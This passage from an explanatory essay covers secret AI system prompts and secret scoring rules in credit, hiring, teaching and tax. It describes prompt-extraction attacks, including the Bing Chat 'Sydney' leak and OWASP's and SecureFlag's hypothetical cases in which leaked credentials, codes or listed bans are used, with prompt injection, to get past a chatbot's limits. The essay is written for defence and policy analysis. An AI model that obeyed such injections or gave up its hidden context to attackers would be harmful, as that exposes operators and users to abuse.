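Li and colleagues found in an experiment that an extracted prompt made a chatbot easier to hijack, though the wording of the attack may explain part of the effect. Outside the laboratory, there are few documented attacks that depended on a leaked or published prompt.

In the Bing Chat case, the attack caused the leak. Users who had read the leaked rules then asked the chatbot about Sydney, its code name, and some long conversations turned hostile or strange. In the best-known one, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose asked early on about the chatbot's code name and instructions, and it later declared its love for him. On 17 February 2023 Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, saying that very long chats could confuse the model. The leaked name may have helped people provoke the chatbot, but users could hold long conversations without knowing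 it.

Nothing in the Grok instructions or the two WhatsApp notes would let an outsider get into an account or move money. The damage to both companies was mainly embarrassment.

Anthropic and xAI publish their chatbots' prompts, which provides a kind of natural test of whether knowing the prompt is enough to break a chatbot. If it were, their chatbots should be among the easiest to attack. The test is limited because attackers can extract most other companies' prompts anyway, so there is no group of reliably secret prompts for comparison. A company that intends to publish a prompt will also keep anything dangerous out of it.

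OWASP's 2025 guideline describes two hypothetical attacks. In one, the prompt contains login details for a tool, and an attacker extracts the prompt and uses them for other purposes. This attack depends on the leak, but only because the developer put the login details in the prompt. In the other, an attacker learns that the prompt forbids offensive content, external links and running code, then uses prompt injection to get past these bans and run code. Seeing the bans may save the attacker some guessing, but the more serious fault is that the system relies on the prompt alone to stop the model from running code.

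OWASP ranked its 2026 list of risks by combining a vote among practitioners, which counted for three quarters of the ranking, with data on real incidents, which counted for one quarter. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the data covered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. Hidden context exposure ranked eighth out of ten, one place lower than system prompt leakage had ranked in the 2025 list, even though the new category is broader.

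This ranking cannot show how often a leak leads to an attack. Vulnerability databases record flaws that people report, whether or not anyone has exploited them, and an attacker who read the prompt first has no reason to mention it. Low counts can also reflect good defences, which is how OWASP explains the small number of recorded prompt injections, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. That explanation is less convincing for leaked prompts, because extraction still works on most models, and companies such as Vercel have stopped trying to prevent it.

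### What OWASP tells developers to do

In August 2026, OWASP changed "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure." The WhatsApp case, which came out two months later, fits the new term because the notes were in help pages. A company that checked only its system prompt for embarrassing or sensitive text would have missed them.

OWASP's 2025 guideline advises developers to keep passwords, access keys, database names and user permission structures in systems that the model cannot read directly, and to enforce critical limits in ordinary software that an auditor can check. If an AI agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends using several agents, each with only the access its task requires. It also recommends a separate check on the model's output rather than an instruction in the prompt, because even a model trained not to reveal its prompt may do so.

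SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* describes a hypothetical support chatbot whose prompt sends users with the code GOLD_42A to a premium service and everyone else to the standard one. An attacker extracts the prompt and uses the code to impersonate a premium customer. Guarding the prompt better would only delay this, whereas having the software look up each customer's status in the account database would make the code useless to anyone else.

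In OWASP's announcement of the 2026 list, its founder, Steve Wilson, recommended a similar approach for AI systems in general (OWASP, 2026). He said developers should assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and put enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do.

OWASP's 2025 guideline is less clear about acceptance rules. It tells developers not to treat the prompt as a secret, but it also says internal decision-making should stay confidential, and warns that someone who learns a bank's $5,000 transaction limit could get around it. Yet OWASP expects attackers to work out many of a prompt's restrictions by using the application, without seeing the wording.

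If a shop moved its $80 refund limit from the chatbot's instructions into the payment system, a customer could still find the limit by bisection and split a $150 claim into two smaller ones. OWASP's guidance covers rule-breaking but not this kind of workaround, in which each claim stays within the limit.

The guidance also offers little to people affected by a hidden rule. The 2026 list rates the severity of an exposure from informational to critical. SecureFlag reserves the lowest level for hidden context that contains no secrets or security-relevant logic, and the highest for cases such as exposed passwords or systems where only secrecy keeps users from other people's data. WhatsApp's notes would probably count as informational, because they are almost useless to an attacker. The scale measures danger to the operator's system, not harm to users, such as a woman who has lost her phone, asks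 the chatbot how to delete her account, and is not told that she can complain to a regulator.

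## Court cases and laws on secret scoring rules

Judges and legislators have had to decide how much of a secret rule people need to see before they can contest a decision in credit, hiring, schools or tax. They have mostly not required anyone to publish the whole formula. An American lender that turns someone down must give reasons and name the federal agency that supervises it. WhatsApp, by contrast, instructed its support chatbot never to send people to a regulator.

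### What a refusal letter reveals

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles Americans to know why a lender refused them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific. A lender can't just write that the applicant missed the required score or did not meet its internal standards. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires it to name the company that supplied the report and state any credit score it used. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it.

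A bank's letter to someone it has refused a credit card might include this:

> We cannot approve your application. The principal reasons are delinquent past or present credit obligations, balances too high compared with credit limits, and the number of recent credit inquiries. Your credit score was 612, on a scale from 300 to 850.

The customer learns from this letter which parts of her record to check. If she finds a late payment that belongs to someone else, she can have it corrected and apply again. If the bank has 20 standard reasons and lists three, there are 1,140 possible combinations, so the letter can carry about ten bits of information, compared with one for a bare refusal. But she does not learn the bank's cut-off, how many points she lost for each problem, or how far her balances would have to fall for her to be approved. The official commentary on Regulation B does not require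 the bank to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

The reasons also depend on how the bank picks them. The commentary accepts several methods. A bank can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. With these invented figures, the two methods give different reasons:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
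|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 90 | 150 | 140 |
| Balances | 70 | 110 | 125 |
| Recent inquiries | 30 | 45 | 40 |
| Length of credit history | 55 | 60 | 90 |

Compared with people who barely passed, she falls furthest short on payments, balances and inquiries. Compared with all applicants, she falls furthest short on payments, balances and length of credit history. A letter based on either comparison would be truthful, but the first would suggest that she stop applying for credit for a while and the second that she keep her oldest card.

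Lenders that use AI must also give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. In 2023 it added that lenders can't just choose the nearest phrase from the government's sample form. If software cuts someone's credit limit because of how they spend money, "purchasing history" is probably too vague. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, not from guidance.

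### When a score counts as a decision

In the United States, the lender has to explain a refusal even if another company calculated the score. A German woman known in court papers as OQ could not get an explanation from anyone after a lender refused her a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

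The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people extra rights over decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide whether calculating a score could itself be such a decision. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the first time the court had interpreted this part of the GDPR.

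The CJEU held that a score is a decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank made a decision, people like OQ would get no explanation of the score's logic, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the bank generally doesn't have the information.

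Such a score is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards. The person must also be able to give their own view, contest the result and have a human step in. The ruling still allows a bank to use a score if its staff actually weigh it against other evidence, but an applicant can't tell from a refusal alone whether they did.

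### How much a company must explain

An Austrian case shows how little a company may explain when it decides what to disclose. A mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but the information it sent her indicated very good credit.

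An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the agency had already complied. CK sued again. An expert appointed by the next court wanted the agency to disclose her data, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. The agency would also have to list other scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check its answer.

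In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company can't meet this duty by sending a complex formula or a detailed account of every step, because most people could not use either. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the company used and how. The court suggested that a company could do this by saying how far different data would have changed the result.

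Such an explanation can reveal a lot. Suppose a phone company adds up weighted points for monthly income and years with the same bank. It tells a refused customer, who earns €1,800 and joined her bank two years ago, that she would have passed with €200 more income or four more years at the bank. She can now work out the whole rule. The company accepts anyone for whom

income/200 + years/4 ≥ 1,800/200 + 2/4 + 1 = 10.5

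An applicant with €1,900 and four years would just pass. The same calculation works for any number of features, as long as the score is a weighted sum and the company gives the change needed for each feature. Lowd and Meek's attack on scoring rules uses most of its queries to find these same changes, so a prober who already has them can skip most of the queries. A company that awards points in bands, or mentions only one possible change, reveals much less.

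Companies can still claim a trade secret, but they no longer judge that claim themselves. As Mondaq's *CJEU Issues Judgment on Balancing the Right of Access* explains, a company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law normally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, but Datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* describes that blanket exclusion as illegal under EU law.

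This procedure is a sensible way to deal with the applicant not knowing the company's formula, but it can be slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after CK first won in Austria, and it then sent the case back to Vienna.

### Germany's scoring law

The German court in OQ's case doubted that the existing law on scoring was valid. Germany replaced that law with section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, published in the federal law gazette on 18 May 2026 (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). Section 37a took effect on 20 November 2026, the date that iff (2026), a financial research institute in Hamburg, had given in advance.

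Section 37a allows companies to use scores to decide on contracts, but they may not base these scores on:

- a person's age, sex or name
- their address data
- payments into or out of their bank accounts
- data from their use of social networks
- sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin

They may not score children, and they must be able to show by a recognised statistical method that the data they use are relevant.

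If someone asks, the company must give them the personal data and criteria behind their score, normally within a month and in plain language. It must also state the weights of the criteria and groups of criteria that affect the score most, what the score means, and who received it. People can contest a decision based on the score and have a human decide.

Under the same act, a lender that refuses a consumer loan because of a credit agency's report must promptly tell the applicant what the report said, which database it came from and what kinds of data counted. This is close to the American rule, except that German applicants can also ask the scorer for the main weights. Section 37a does not require anyone to publish a formula, so SCHUFA went further than the section requires when it published the points for its new score.

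The bans on using certain data were more disputed than the duty to explain. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, objected that a ban without exceptions on using address and account data would endanger established fraud prevention methods. Legislators kept the ban. The credit agency CRIF had argued in a lobbying entry, *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024), that parts of an earlier draft breached EU law.

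Banning a feature does not stop a scorer from using other features that correlate with it. A scorer that may not use age can still use the age of a person's oldest credit card, which tends to be lower for younger people. The text also doesn't define address data, so it is unclear whether a scorer may count how long someone has lived in the same place. That was one of the criteria that drew complaints about SCHUFA's score.

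People may also find these rights hard to use. One man told a consumer advice centre that SCHUFA had the wrong record of how long he had lived at his address, and would correct it only if he paid for an official certificate of residence. Vzbv asks whether the law will reliably cover every outside credit score, and how people will learn whether they were refused a particular loan or phone contract because of their score.

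### Job applicants who never saw their scores

In January 2026, two American job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI under the FCRA. Employers use Eightfold's software to score and rank candidates. The applicants' lawyers, Outten & Golden and Towards Justice, set out the claims in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*. Everything in it is an allegation unless Eightfold accepts it or a court finds it true.

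Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for jobs at PayPal through web pages with Eightfold's name in the address, and did not get an interview. According to the complaint, Eightfold gave each candidate a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, and employers often rejected people with low scores before any human read their applications. The lawyers allege that Eightfold drew on the application and on other data such as social media profiles, location and online activity. They make the claim about Kistler's own data "upon information and belief", meaning they expect to prove it but do not yet have direct evidence.

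Much of the complaint's account of Eightfold's scoring method comes from the company's website, a blog post by one of its engineers and a patent. The software compares the candidate's skills and job titles with those the employer wants, and the candidate with successful employees. It also estimates how likely the candidate is to join such a company. A model trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes then combines these features into the score. So an applicant could read roughly how Eightfold scores people, but could not see her own score or the data behind it.

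The legal question is whether the Match Score is a "consumer report". The FCRA's definition covers information about someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics that a reporting agency supplies for use in decisions on credit, insurance or employment. If the Match Score is one, employers must tell applicants about the report and get their permission beforehand. Before rejecting applicants because of it, employers must also send them a copy and give them a chance to dispute it.

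When the case began, Eightfold said that its platform uses data that candidates choose to share or its customers provide, and that it does not scrape social media. The source of the data matters legally. *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* suggests two possible defences: an exemption for information about a company's own dealings with a person might apply, and Eightfold may not be a reporting agency at all. But Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) argues that the case for calling something a consumer report grows stronger as software moves from organising facts, such as job titles, to judging a candidate's qualities.

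The complaint also relies on a CFPB circular from October 2024. Cooley's *CFPB Says FCRA May Govern Background Report Providers and Users* (2024) explains that the bureau thought the act often covers scores that employers buy from other companies. The bureau withdrew the circular in 2025. A judge can still find its reasoning persuasive, but Kistler and Bhaumik can no longer present it as the agency's current view.

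The case later moved to a federal court in California. It was still at the pleading stage in late April, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). On 1 October, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still listed it as a test of whether the FCRA covers such scores. A case against Workday, another hiring software company, has gone further on a different question, whether the company's software unlawfully screened out applicants. Workday must face those claims, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), but the ruling did not decide whether they were true.

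If Kistler won, she would have a right to see and correct the report, but she would not get the formula. Even her right to see the score might be disputed, because the FCRA's general right to see one's file does not cover risk scores and similar predictors. Still, a copy of the data would be more useful than the formula to someone whom the software has confused with another person or listed under the wrong job title.

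### Teachers who could not check their ratings

Houston's public school district used a system called EVAAS to rate teachers by comparing their pupils' test results with the results it predicted. The district wanted most of the teachers it rated ineffective to leave. A private company, SAS, ran the calculations and kept the method secret, even from the district. According to the teachers' expert, nobody could verify a score from the data alone, without the company's equations, source code and assumptions.

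Mistakes were also hard to correct. Each teacher's rating depended on the results of others, so recalculating one could change them all. For this reason, the district told teachers it would not recalculate a score.

The teachers' union sued, mainly claiming that the district was denying teachers the fair procedure that the US Constitution guarantees before a public employer takes away a protected job. In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, allowed that claim to go to trial but rejected the others, including one that the scores were too irrational to use at all. Smith did not order SAS to reveal its method. He reasoned that if a public agency makes important decisions with a secret algorithm that nobody can properly challenge, the remedy is to end the policy and leave the trade secret alone.

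The two sides settled that October, before trial. The district agreed not to use these scores to dismiss teachers as long as teachers could not verify them, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. SAS kept its scoring method secret but lost an important use for it. This approach makes the organisation that chose a secret system bear the consequences of the secrecy. It would not help Kistler, though, because the constitutional guarantee applies to governments, not to private employers such as PayPal.

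### Why the tax office can keep its audit rules secret

Tax law gives secret scoring rules their strongest legal protection. Philip and Susan Long, who had spent years suing the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for data on its audits, won an appeal in 1979. Congress responded in 1981 by changing the tax code. The government now does not have to disclose the standards it uses to choose returns for audit, or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement.

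The reasoning is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a trader can gain $300 by inventing expenses, but would lose $4,000 if caught. If he thinks he has a one in ten chance of an audit, cheating costs him $130 on average:

0.9 × $300 − 0.1 × $4,000 = −$130

Suppose the IRS announces that it audits traders whose expenses exceed 40% of their income. A trader at 30% can invent expenses up to the limit without risk. Raising the penalty would not help, because he knows nobody will check. If the IRS instead picked one return in ten at random, it could announce this and still deter him. Secrecy is valuable because the IRS wants to aim its audits at suspicious returns rather than spread them evenly.

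A secret audit rule also does less damage to people's rights than a secret lending rule. It determines whose return the IRS examines, while public law sets how much tax they owe. A taxpayer who disagrees with the outcome can go to the Tax Court before paying, whereas CK's score ended her application. An audit still takes an honest person's time and causes worry, so it matters whom the IRS picks.

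Congress's tax committees, the Government Accountability Office and the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration can examine how the IRS selects returns to audit. Researchers can too, if the government gives them data. In 2023 Hadi Elzayn and colleagues, some of whom worked at the Treasury, published an analysis of confidential tax records estimating that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The IRS doesn't record race, so they inferred it from taxpayers' names and where they lived. Much of the difference came from audits of people who claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers. The IRS later told Congress that its own early findings also pointed to a higher audit rate for Black taxpayers.

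No individual taxpayer could have found this pattern from a single audit letter, even with a full explanation of why the IRS chose that return. The researchers found it without publishing the selection rule, but they needed the government's permission to see the records, which limited the independence of their check.

### Four scholarly positions

In *The Scored Society* (2014), Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale argued that people should be able to see and correct all the data about them, and that regulators should be able to test scoring systems for bias. Ideally, they wrote, the public should also be able to inspect the systems' logic. They also suggested letting people see how changes, such as paying off a card, would affect their score. The Houston case supports their view that people cannot contest what they cannot check. But a tool for trying out changes is also ideal for probing a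 system, because users can test as many changes as they like.

*The Algorithm Game* (2018), by Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky, describes scoring as a series of moves and countermoves, in which people adapt to a rule and its owner then changes it. A law that requires disclosure may make decisions less accurate or favour people who are good at gaming. The owner may respond by making the rules more complicated, or by using data that are harder to fake but more intrusive. Bambauer and Zarsky do not conclude that secrecy is always best, since gaming can also protect people from a bad rule.

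Cofone and Strandburg reply that an operator should have to show that harmful gaming is likely. The tax example meets their test for harmful gaming, because a trader can keep his expenses below a known limit while still cheating. So does the sale of places on strangers' credit cards. SCHUFA's points for having no payment problems don't meet the test, because people keep them by paying on time. An operator may also want secrecy to avoid competition or embarrassment, which is a good reason for a court or regulator to examine its claim, as the CJEU now requires.

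In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Code doesn't show which version an agency ran, and most people can't read it. They proposed that the agency make a cryptographic commitment to its rule in advance, which keeps the rule secret but makes any later change detectable. A zero-knowledge proof can then show that a person's result came from the committed rule and their own data, without revealing the rule.

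This would have answered CK's suspicion that the agency had described a different process from the one it used, but it would not have revealed the bias at St George's medical school, where the program applied the same unfair rule to everyone. Someone with the authority to inspect the rule still has to judge it, unless the agency can also prove that the rule has a particular property, such as ignoring applicants' names.

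### Who should see what at the refund shop

These positions conflict less if different people receive different information, an arrangement known as tiered disclosure. The shop with the refund chatbot could divide it like this:

| | Customer | Auditor | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 and 30-day limits | The limit that affected her claim, with the figure | All limits, and the software that enforces them | Both limits |
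| Claims sent to staff | How to ask for a person | Which claims went to staff, and what happened to them | That anyone can ask for a person |
| Fraud checks | The two checks she must pass | The full list, and how the shop picks from it | That the shop uses random checks |
| System prompt and model | Nothing | The full prompt, other hidden context and a copy to test | A summary of the auditor's findings |
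| Past decisions | Her own claim and the data used | Complete records, without customers' names | Approval rates, and how often staff reverse a refusal |

Suppose a customer asks for $95 back for a broken kettle she bought 12 days ago. The chatbot replies that her claim is recent enough but exceeds the $80 limit for automatic refunds, and that she can ask a member of staff to decide. She now knows why the refund wasn't automatic and what she can do next. Hiding the limit would do little to protect the shop, since anyone can find it in ten claims. To stop people from splitting a claim, the shop's software can add up all claims on the same order. A customer who claims separately for a $75 coat and its $75 lining would then exceed the limit.

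The shop should remove the lawyer clause. If every customer can ask to speak to a person, the shop doesn't need to reserve staff for people who mention a lawyer, and it has no secret to protect. If it kept the clause, the auditor could use the records to check whether customers who knew their rights got better results.

The fraud checks are worth hiding because they stop working once fraudsters can prepare photos for all of them. When a customer fails a check, the shop can tell her which photo was missing or unclear without showing her the other checks.

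The auditor has to look for things that neither the shop nor its customers know, such as whether the chatbot has learned to favor polite claims. With a copy of the chatbot, the auditor can test for this without having to place real orders or stay within rate limits.

The auditor also needs to know that customers get the same chatbot. Each day, the shop could publish a short digital fingerprint of its prompt, model version and refund rules, and later show the auditor the originals. The fingerprint also has to include a long random number, because otherwise an outsider who guessed the format of a secret rule could compute the fingerprint for every limit from $1 to $1,000 and see which one matched.

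An independent audit could easily cost a small shop more than it loses to mistaken refusals, and an auditor may hesitate to criticise the shop that pays it. For $80 refunds, clear reasons and a quick review by staff may be enough. A bank or a large employer makes far more important decisions and could spread the cost of an audit over many more people.
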